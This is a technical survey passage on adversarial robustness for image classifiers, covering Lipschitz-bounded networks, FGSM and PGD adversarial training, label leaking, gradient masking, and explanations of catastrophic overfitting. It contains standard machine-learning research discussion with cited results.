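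To find out why earlier attempts had failed, they took a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and replaced its ReLUs with smooth units. With GELUs, the gradient penalty gave almost the same clean and robust accuracy as adversarial training, whereas with ReLUs, clean accuracy fell sharply and robust accuracy barely rose. The slope of a ReLU is constant except for a jump at zero, so the derivative of the penalty carries no information about units that are about to switch on or off. The slope of a smooth unit changes gradually, which provides that information. Finlay and Oberman may have gotten useful results on CIFAR-10 with ReLUs because they used a finite step. Later researchers penalized curvature directly.

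A penalty computed only on training images also may not keep gradients small around new ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average gradient norms predicted vulnerability closely, but that the norms differed strikingly between training and test images. They suggested that, away from the training data, a network's gradients may return to those of an untrained network.

### Networks whose slope has a limit everywhere

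A bound on the Lipschitz constant applies to every input, so it holds even where the function bends and for new images. It is hard to keep the bound both small and meaningful, because the product of the layers' bounds can greatly overstate the slope, as in the two-layer example.

Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, address this by adding a penalty for each weight matrix W:

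(β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖_F²,

where β sets the strength and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when W is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves the length of every vector. The contractive penalty pushes the weights toward zero, but this one pushes every stretching factor toward 1. If no layer stretches or shrinks anything, the product of the layers' bounds is 1, and it no longer overstates the slope of the linear layers.

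*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains why Parseval networks still lack a strict guarantee. Only a few steps toward orthogonality are practical after each training update, so the matrices end up only approximately orthogonal. The small errors compound across layers. If each of 30 layers can stretch a vector by 5%, the bound for the network is 1.05³⁰, or about 4.3.

Newer methods build the limit on the Lipschitz constant into each layer. The simplest divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. Others generate an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ. The resulting network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and one forward pass is enough to certify an image. The guaranteed L2 radius is the gap between the two largest logits, divided by √2.

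For a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, certifying a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, takes a lead of only 0.2 between the top two class scores. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2, but changing the image by about 0.07 was enough to erase it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 certified a radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a lead of 0.34. Such a network needs a loss function that rewards large leads, or its certified radii will be correct but close to zero.

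Randomized smoothing also derives its certified radius from a Lipschitz bound. If p is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ as a function of the image, which gives the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p). *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks as the two leading approaches to certified L2 robustness.

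A certificate can also be wrong because the program that computes it is flawed. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one widely used certifier that exposed exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58 for a model that had adversarial examples within that distance. The usual method for finding a matrix's largest singular value approaches the answer from below, so if it stops early, the computed Lipschitz constant is too small and the certified radius is too large.

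In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reported the highest certified accuracies so far for this kind of network. They kept the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training and replaced convolutions with simple shifts, which let them train networks with up to two billion parameters. The table compares their best results with those of BRONet, the leading network of 2025, and with undefended networks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and certifies at the stated L2 radius.

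| Network | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | – | – |
| BRONet (2025) | CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| Undefended Swin transformer | ImageNet | 84.2% | – | – |
| BRONet (2025) | ImageNet | 52.3% | 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |

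On CIFAR-10, the drop in clean accuracy has shrunk to about three points, partly because of extra training images from a diffusion model. On ImageNet, it is still 27 points. A separate LipNeXt network trained for a radius of 1 on ImageNet had a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%.

These radii are small. A change of one brightness step in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of 0.22, which exceeds 36/255. The usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 norm about twelve times that radius. Brau and colleagues report that the best adversarially trained network keeps 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this budget, but only against the attacks researchers have tried.

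## Adversarial training with a single gradient step

Adversarial training, unlike a gradient penalty, uses the loss at the end of the attacker's step. In the 2013 retraining experiment, finding each adversarial example took a slow L-BFGS search. The linearity view made this search seem unnecessary. If the loss is nearly linear within the budget, FGSM finds nearly the worst change with one gradient computation, which is fast enough to generate new adversarial examples at every training update.

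Goodfellow and colleagues trained their networks to minimize

α·J(x, y) + (1 − α)·J(x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), y),

where J is the loss, x the image and y its correct label. Their first guess for α, 0.5, worked well enough that they tried no other value. They recomputed the adversarial versions throughout training, so each one targeted the network's current weights.

### Logistic regression, where one step is exact

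FGSM is exact for a linear classifier with two classes, so the effect of adversarial training is easy to calculate in that case. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the classifier give class 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b))), where b is a constant. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)).

The worst change within an L-infinity budget of ε is −ε·y·sign(w). It lowers the margin by ε times the weights' L1 norm, ‖w‖₁. Training only on adversarial examples therefore minimizes

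log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m)).

The formula printed in the 2014 paper agrees with this for y = 1 but has the wrong sign on the ε term for y = −1.

L1 weight decay, a common way to keep weights small, also uses ‖w‖₁, but adds it to the loss:

log(1 + exp(−m)) + λ‖w‖₁.

The difference between adversarial training and L1 weight decay matters once the classifier does well. With 784 weights of average magnitude 0.05 and a perturbation size ε of 0.25, ε‖w‖₁ is 9.8. An image with a margin of 5 has a clean loss of 0.007 and an adversarial loss of 4.8. For an image with a margin of 15, the adversarial loss is only 0.006, so the penalty almost disappears. Weight decay with λ = 0.25 would add 9.8 in both cases.

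Scaling up the weights doesn't move the boundary, so the penalty can fade only for images whose L-infinity distance from the boundary, m/‖w‖₁, is greater than ε. An ordinary logistic regression model that classified 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25, so almost none of the digits were more than 0.25 from its boundary. If no choice of weights can put the boundary more than ε from most images, adversarial training makes the classifier fit the data worse.

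Weight decay exaggerates the danger further when there are many classes, because it assumes the attacker can change every class score independently, when a single change to the image usually can't align with all the classes' weight vectors. Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained maxout networks on MNIST using adversarial examples with a perturbation budget of 0.25. When they instead applied L1 weight decay to the first layer, a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, left the network with an error above 5% on its training set. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but did not improve its accuracy on new digits.

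### The 2014 experiments

Adversarial training lowered the test error of a maxout network with 240 units per layer from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network to 1,600 units per layer and used its error on adversarial validation digits to decide when to stop training. The larger network's error was 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.782% over five runs with it. That average was the best result reported for networks that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, though it was not statistically different from an earlier 0.79%. On 10,000 test digits, the drop from 0.94% to 0.782% means about 16 fewer errors.

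The effect on FGSM examples was much larger. As controls, the researchers trained networks on images with random noise instead of adversarial changes.

| Training | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Every pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

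Random changes mostly cancel in the dot product, so they often leave the loss unchanged or even lower it. The controls show that the gain came from the choice of direction. They are not evidence for the linearity view over the pocket view, because the pocket view also predicts that random noise will rarely reach an adversarial example.

The test used FGSM, the same attack as the training, so it shows that the network had learned to handle FGSM but not how it would fare against an attack with more steps. Adversarial examples made for the original network caused a 19.6% error rate in the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples made for the adversarially trained network itself. This already hinted at gradient masking, because a transfer attack did better than a white-box one.

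Goodfellow and colleagues also tried changing the outputs of hidden layers, an approach that had seemed most useful in 2013. When those outputs had no upper limit, training made them very large, so a change of fixed size hardly mattered. This lowered the training loss by making the attack ineffective. Later experiments showed that the same could happen when the attack changed only the pixels.

### Label leaking

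Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on 50 machines and replaced half the images in each batch with adversarial versions. They drew a new perturbation size for each image, up to 16/255 of the pixel range, because networks trained with a fixed size resisted only that size.

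When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM, it classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of adversarial images at a budget of 8/255. They named this effect, in which the attack makes images easier to classify, label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the change to an image, and its method is so simple and predictable that a network can learn to recognize the label from the change.

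Label leaking, in which a network recognizes an image more easily after FGSM has changed it, is possible because the gradient describes the loss only at the start of the step. FGSM moves the image in a direction that initially raises the loss for the correct label, but the loss can fall below its starting value by the end of the step. A linear classifier cannot leak labels in this way, because its loss never falls along the FGSM direction. Label leaking therefore shows that the trained network is far from linear over a distance of ε.

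In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023), He, Li and colleagues found direct evidence that networks use the FGSM change to identify the label. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, gave each image a random label, and computed the FGSM change for that label. At a budget of 16/255, the network returned the random label for more than 90% of the images at the peak, although an ordinary network would do so for fewer than 10%. At 8/255, the peak was about 40%. In one example, small steps along the FGSM direction fooled the network, but steps close to the full budget increased its confidence in the label used in the attack.

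He and colleagues traced much of the effect to a tiny part of the network. Removing one of the 64 channels in the first layer cut accuracy on FGSM examples at 8/255 from 99.3% to 13.0% but barely changed accuracy on clean images. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes a related effect in a CIFAR-10 network, which correctly classified most of the clean images it had misclassified once the attack was applied to them.

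Three other groups trained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM examples and tested them against perturbations of up to 8/255: Mądry and colleagues, Wang and Zhang (*Bilateral Adversarial Training*, 2018), and Vivek and Babu (*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, 2020).

| Experiment | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under a multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, wide network | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
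| Wang and Zhang | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Vivek and Babu | 94.0% | 98.5% | 0.01% |

Kurakin and colleagues also checked the 2014 MNIST network for label leaking. They counted a label as leaked if the network classified an adversarial digit correctly when the attack used the true label but incorrectly when it didn't. With a perturbation limit of 0.3, this happened for only 79 of the 10,000 test digits. The attack caused many more errors than that, which explains why nobody had noticed the leaking.

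They avoided using the true label by taking one step toward the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. This removed the leaking on ImageNet. Accuracy under the same one-step attack at 16/255 rose from 29.5% for an ordinary network to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%. But an iterative version of the attack reduced the trained network's accuracy to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary one. Training on iterative examples did not help either, and Kurakin and colleagues suggested that it might require much larger networks.

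Label leaking can occur even when the training examples are made without the true label. Wang and Zhang trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step examples aimed at the least likely class, and it scored higher on FGSM examples (97.9%) than on clean images (92.6%). Its accuracy fell to zero on examples made with seven gradient steps. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also reports leaking without true labels and suggests that it occurs because a step along the gradient can lower the loss. If so, label leaking is one effect of a more general failure of the linear approximation.

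### The degenerate minimum

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained the failure by examining what single-step training actually minimizes. A developer wants a network h with a low loss on the worst input within the budget, but the training measures only the loss on the FGSM example. A sufficiently flexible network can make that loss small in two ways. It can become robust, so that

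L(h(x_FGSM), y) ≈ max L(h(x′), y) ≈ 0,

where the maximum covers every x′ within ε of the image x. Or its loss can curve so sharply near x that FGSM misses the dangerous inputs:

L(h(x_FGSM), y) ≪ max L(h(x′), y).

Tramèr and colleagues called the second solution a degenerate minimum. It is a form of gradient masking that lowers the training loss by making the adversarial examples weak. With ordinary overfitting to FGSM, the examples would stay as strong as before and the network would learn to classify them.

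They examined the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained with the least-likely-class attack. The table compares it with an ordinary Inception v3 under perturbations of up to 16/256. Both networks misclassified 22.0% of clean images.

| Measurement | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss reached by the one-step attack, as a share of an iterative attack's | 19% | 7% |
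| Error under the one-step attack | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error under one-step examples made for Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Error under a random step followed by one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Error under two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The adversarially trained network made more errors on examples transferred from an undefended network than on examples made for it. Examples made for it were also less effective against other networks. They caused a 31.1% error rate in an ordinary Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples made for the ordinary Inception v3.

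The clearest evidence comes from an attack that starts with a random step. The attacker first raises or lowers every pixel at random by half the allowed amount, which moves the image out of the sharply curved region, and then uses the other half for one gradient step. This raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. It also caused more errors than two gradient steps, so for this network a random direction was a better first step than the gradient at the original image.

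The average gradient norm was higher in the adversarially trained network (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10), so small gradients were not the cause. To first order, FGSM training penalizes the input gradient, so the norm should fall. The least-likely-class attack differs slightly from FGSM, but the increase suggests that the first-order account no longer described this network.

In Vivek and Babu's experiments on CIFAR-10, training on FGSM examples eventually made the linear approximation unreliable. After 4,000 updates, FGSM and PGD raised the average loss by similar amounts at a perturbation budget of 8/255. After 60,000 updates, PGD raised it far more than FGSM did.

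These results support one part of the linearity view and weaken another. As the view predicts, a single step often fools ordinary networks, though even on these networks it reached only 19% of the loss that many steps reached. The view also proposes making networks less linear as the cure. Single-step training did make the network less linear near the data, but adversarial examples remained within the budget. When nonlinearity only bends the loss around each image, FGSM fails to find adversarial examples that still exist.

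A network that stays close to linear is less able to learn this solution. Tramèr and colleagues trained several networks on MNIST, and a fully connected one remained very close to linear. After adversarial training, FGSM still reached 16% of an iterative attack's loss on that network, compared with 0% on two convolutional networks. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* that multi-step training can also end in a degenerate minimum, but they observed this on MNIST and not on CIFAR-10.

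### Ensemble adversarial training

The degenerate minimum exists because the network being trained also determines how strong its training examples are. To counter this, Tramèr and colleagues generated some of the examples from other networks, trained beforehand and kept fixed. For each batch, they chose at random between the current network and one of the fixed ones. The current network cannot weaken a fixed network's examples, and many of them will still fool it because adversarial examples transfer.

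On Inception ResNet v2, the worst attack transferred from networks not used in training caused an error rate of 44.4% in the ordinary network, 34.5% after standard single-step training and 27.0% after ensemble training. Clean error was about 20% in all three. Ensemble training also reduced gradient masking. In two Inception v3 networks, the loss caused by the one-step attack rose from 7% of the iterative attack's loss to 13% and 18%.

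The ensemble-trained network scored 95.3% in the opening round of the 2017 NIPS competition, first among 70 entries. Tramèr and colleagues then released it, and most of the top entries in the final round built on it. The overall winner, the classifier-guided denoiser, fell to 11.8% accuracy against some attacks. An entry that randomly altered images before passing them to the ensemble-trained network kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack, including white-box attacks on the released network.

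Ensemble training was a defense against transferred examples, and Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that iterative white-box attacks still defeated it. Stronger transfer attacks soon reduced its advantage. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) used one to lower its ImageNet accuracy on transferred examples from 66.6% to 47.1%.

Vivek and Babu later found that ensemble adversarial training gave little white-box protection. Under PGD at 8/255, three ensemble-trained CIFAR-10 networks kept between 0.85% and 7.11% accuracy, while a PGD-trained network kept 47.9%. Ensemble-trained networks kept about 3% on 100 ImageNet classes and less than 0.4% on MNIST. The same CIFAR-10 networks did classify at least 80% of transferred examples correctly. Using fixed networks in ensemble training had made the training examples more varied, but each example still came from a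 single gradient step.

Adding a random step was a way to avoid the degenerate minimum with less computation, but the results were mixed. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on examples that began with a random step, and PGD reduced its accuracy to 18.0%. Wang and Zhang had more success on CIFAR-10. Their FGSM-trained network kept 46.4% accuracy against a seven-step gradient attack when trained with a random start, compared with 0% without one. However, severe label leaking returned when they trained with perturbation budgets of 12/255 or 16/255.

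Single-step training can now reach nearly 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even under AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 49.6% for a method that replaces the sign in FGSM with a different one-step perturbation. A control with the ordinary FGSM step reached 49.3% in two of three runs. In the third, its accuracy under a ten-step attack suddenly fell from 47% to 16%.

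## Multi-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training failed because a network could learn to resist attacks that used one gradient step while remaining vulnerable to other perturbations within the allowed size. Mądry and colleagues instead started from what training should achieve, without assuming that one step finds the worst allowed perturbation.

### The min-max objective

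They looked for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where L is the loss, x an image, y its label and δ the attacker's change. The inner maximization is the attack on the current network, and the outer minimization is the training. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no attack within the budget can fool the network on it. FGSM training replaces L in the inner problem with its linear approximation. Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead.

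The loss has many local maxima within the budget, so PGD could get stuck at a poor one. To check, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The maxima it reached were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same. Some of the changes had a negative dot product with the input gradient at the original image, so a linear approximation there would have predicted that they reduce the loss.

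Madry et al. used Danskin's theorem to justify their weight updates. It implies that the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to the weights θ is the gradient of the loss at the worst input. A developer can therefore train on the PGD example as if it were a normal image. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum. ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in practice.

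Robust training also needed larger networks. Small networks that could learn the task from ordinary images gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

The first CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven steps at a budget of 8/255, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the figures were 98.8% and 89.3%.

Later networks have done much better on CIFAR-10. *Auto-ART* lists a robust accuracy of 70.7% for a leading network from 2023. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a WideResNet-94-16 first on RobustBench, with an accuracy of about 74% under AutoAttack and about 94% on clean images. Robust accuracy is lower on ImageNet, even at half the budget. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one convolutional network had a clean accuracy of 75.0% and a robust accuracy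 of 53.6% under AutoAttack at 4/255 on a sample of 1,000 images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' adversarially trained Swin transformer did slightly better on both measures, with a robust accuracy of 56.1%.

### The random start

Each PGD step requires another pass backward through the network, so multi-step training takes several times as long as ordinary training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to a single step but started it from a random point δ₀ within the budget:

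δ = clip(δ₀ + α·sign(∇ₓL(x + δ₀, y))).

Here α is the step size, and "clip" limits the change in each pixel to ε. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255, tested with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts. All the networks used the same techniques for faster training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
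| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Tramèr and colleagues had tried a random start in 2017 with much less success, using a different starting distribution and a half-size gradient step. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on MNIST over ten runs. The older one averaged 34.6% robust accuracy and varied widely from run to run, while theirs averaged 86.2% and varied little. They also ran an exact verification program on small MNIST networks. It certified 96.8% of the digits at a budget of 0.1 after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. Because the program does not depend on gradients, gradient masking cannot explain the robustness of those networks.

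In both failed runs in the table, the network first became fairly robust and then lost all its robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs, or passes through the training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Stopping the first run before the collapse preserved a robust accuracy of 38.9%, but clean accuracy was only 71.1%.

### How the collapse happens

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. At first, FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD, and the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

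A new network with random weights is close to linear around each image, so FGSM initially finds strong examples, and the network can classify them only by becoming more robust. Eventually the network reaches the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described, where the loss along the FGSM step rises and then falls again before the end. The FGSM examples are now harmless, so the network is in effect training on ordinary images, and its clean accuracy can rise.

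*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a bend in a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255. The network's accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255, so an attacker did more damage with a smaller change. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting and attributes it to training with a fixed, fairly large step.

### Gradient alignment

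To measure how linear the loss is around an image, Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined gradient alignment as the average of

cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y)),

where η is a random change within the budget and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If the loss is linear within the budget, the gradient is the same everywhere and the alignment is 1. If the two gradients are at right angles, it is 0. In their ResNet-18, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch of the collapse.

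They reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. On an unaltered image, most of this filter's ReLU units were off and contributed nothing to the gradient. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient's direction. Setting the filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks. However, He and colleagues later found one first-layer channel that accounted for much of a network's accuracy on FGSM examples.

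Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

λ·[1 − cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y))],

where λ sets its weight. Unlike a gradient penalty, it depends only on the gradient's direction and not on its length. With GradAlign, FGSM training did not collapse at budgets of up to 32/255, or at 8/255 over 200 epochs, but it took about three times as long as plain FGSM training. The fact that a penalty on misalignment prevents the collapse is better evidence of a causal role for local nonlinearity than the timing alone.

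Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disputed why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues had suggested that it makes the training examples more varied, since FGSM from the original image always changes each pixel by exactly ε, up or down. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran PGD training but moved each pixel's final change to either +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the added variety was not essential.

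*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* argues that the random start mainly makes the perturbation smaller, and the linear approximation is more accurate for smaller perturbations. After clipping, a step of 10/255 from a random start gives a perturbation with about the same average L2 norm as changing every pixel by 7/255. With early stopping in both cases, FGSM training reached 45.4% robust accuracy using a step of 7/255 and no random start, compared with 45.6% using a random start.

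*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the random start helps training recover after a collapse begins. In one test, FGSM training without a random start switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network began to collapse. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust. The paper's explanation is compatible with the one based on length, since shorter changes could make collapse less likely and recovery easier.

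A random start did not reliably prevent catastrophic overfitting. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it raised the largest perturbation budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. On ImageNet, by contrast, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, while the version with a random start collapsed at 6/255. The two researchers did not repeat the ImageNet runs enough times to know whether this was typical.

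### Slope and curvature

Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed excessive linearity for adversarial examples, but these networks lost their robustness when they became less linear near the data. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues had already addressed this apparent contradiction in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), where they wrote that linearity of the loss is "on the contrary, beneficial for robustness".

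One study measured the curvature of the loss with the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the pixels. The Hessian's eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions, and all of them are zero for a linear function. Fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples greatly reduced the curvature and also reduced the advantage of multi-step attacks over single-step ones. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under single-step FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD.

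The drop in curvature could have been a side effect of some other change that made the network robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore trained networks without adversarial examples, adding a penalty called CURE:

‖∇ₓL(x + h·z) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²,

where z is a direction in which the loss tends to curve strongly and h is a small distance. At 8/255, a wide network trained this way kept 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD. An ordinary network kept 0.0%, and an adversarially trained one kept 45.8%.

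Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x)|.

After adversarial training with one or two steps, γ was around 10. With four or more steps, it was around 0.1. For any allowed change δ,

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ₓL(x)| + γ(ε, x).

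The first term is the change in the loss predicted from the slope at the image, and the second is the most that curvature can add to it. Qin and colleagues penalized both. On CIFAR-10, their best network kept 52.8% accuracy under their strongest attack at 8/255, compared with 49.8% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. On ImageNet, their method reached 47% accuracy under attack at 4/255 and trained about five times as fast as adversarial training.

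The inequality resolves the contradiction, because the loss near an image can rise steeply, bend upward, or do both. Suppose a change of size t in some direction raises the loss by

g·t + ½·ν·t²,

where g is the slope and ν the curvature, and suppose the label flips once the loss has risen by 0.6.

| Slope g | Curvature ν | Smallest change that flips the label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.035 |
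| 2 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.050 |

The two functions with no curvature are equally linear, but the less steep one tolerates a change five times as large. The 2014 dot-product argument is about slope, and a function can be nearly linear without being steep.

Training that lowers the slope can still reduce the distance to the boundary if it raises the curvature too much. For example, if the slope falls from 10 to 2 but the curvature rises from 0 to 400, the distance falls from 0.060 to 0.050.

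Curvature can also help the defender if the loss bends downward. With a slope of 10 and a curvature of −100, the loss rises by at most 0.5, at t = 0.1, and the label never flips in that direction. A saturating unit could provide this kind of nonlinearity. But an image can be perturbed in thousands of directions, and the attacker can choose one in which the loss bends upward.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved the general version for a loss that is exactly quadratic near the image. If the loss must rise by c to flip the label, the L2 norm of the smallest change that does so is at least

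(‖g‖/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1),

where g is now the input gradient and ν is the largest curvature in any direction, assumed to be positive. In one dimension, this is the exact formula for the two curved examples in the table. The guaranteed distance shrinks as either the slope or the curvature grows, so a network near its training images should be both gentle and close to linear.

### Drift, triggers and fine-tuning

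Loss of local linearity describes how the network changes at the collapse, but not why training moves the weights to that state. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked for the cause in the weights of a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch.

Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the single-step and multi-step attack directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The robustness of a running average of the weights, which changes more slowly, stayed at 44% to 46% throughout.

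Pan also measured robustness and training loss along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. After the collapse, moving along this line removed 69% to 77% of the robustness but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%. Pan concluded that the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss, so training does not correct the drift. Pan proposed resetting the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on a validation set drops by more than eight percentage points.

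Combined with a stronger single-step method, the remedy gave 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Multi-step training of the same small network reached 44.3%, or 50.5% with weight averaging. There is little evidence for the remedy on CIFAR-10, because only one of the four runs needed a reset. The remedy also fails for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift, which suggests that random wandering does not fully explain the collapse, even in the kind of network used to document it.

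In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead compared the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern, or trigger, in the training images so that the network later responds to it and ignores the rest of the picture. They argued that FGSM changes contain a weak trigger for each class, and that a collapsed network processes it through a separate pathway. This extends He and colleagues' finding that networks can predict an image's label from the FGSM change.

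To test the idea, they added a term to the training loss that pushes each image's change away from the average change for its class. At a budget of 16/255, single-step training with a random start ended with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the term raised this to 14.8% and prevented the collapse. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images helped only briefly. Penalizing weights far from their layer's average also prevented the collapse, which they took as a sign that the separate pathway depends on unusually large or small weights.

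The two accounts disagree about whether collapse helps the network fit its training examples. Zhao and colleagues argue that the network learns a shortcut that makes these examples easier to classify, while Pan argues that it drifts without reaching a lower training loss. The jump in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded favors a shortcut, since a network that suddenly classifies twice as many FGSM examples correctly would normally have a lower loss on them. Pan's flat training loss is evidence against a shortcut, but Pan trained with softened labels, which keep the loss above roughly 1.5 even for a perfect network. A large gain in accuracy could therefore look like a small relative change in the loss.

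The order of events is less disputed. Teymourian and colleagues saw gradient alignment begin to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. In Pan's runs, the cosine between the two attack directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. The loss surface therefore bends before robustness falls, whether the cause is drift or a shortcut. Teymourian and colleagues propose preventing catastrophic overfitting by varying the step size, so that the network cannot adapt to one distance.

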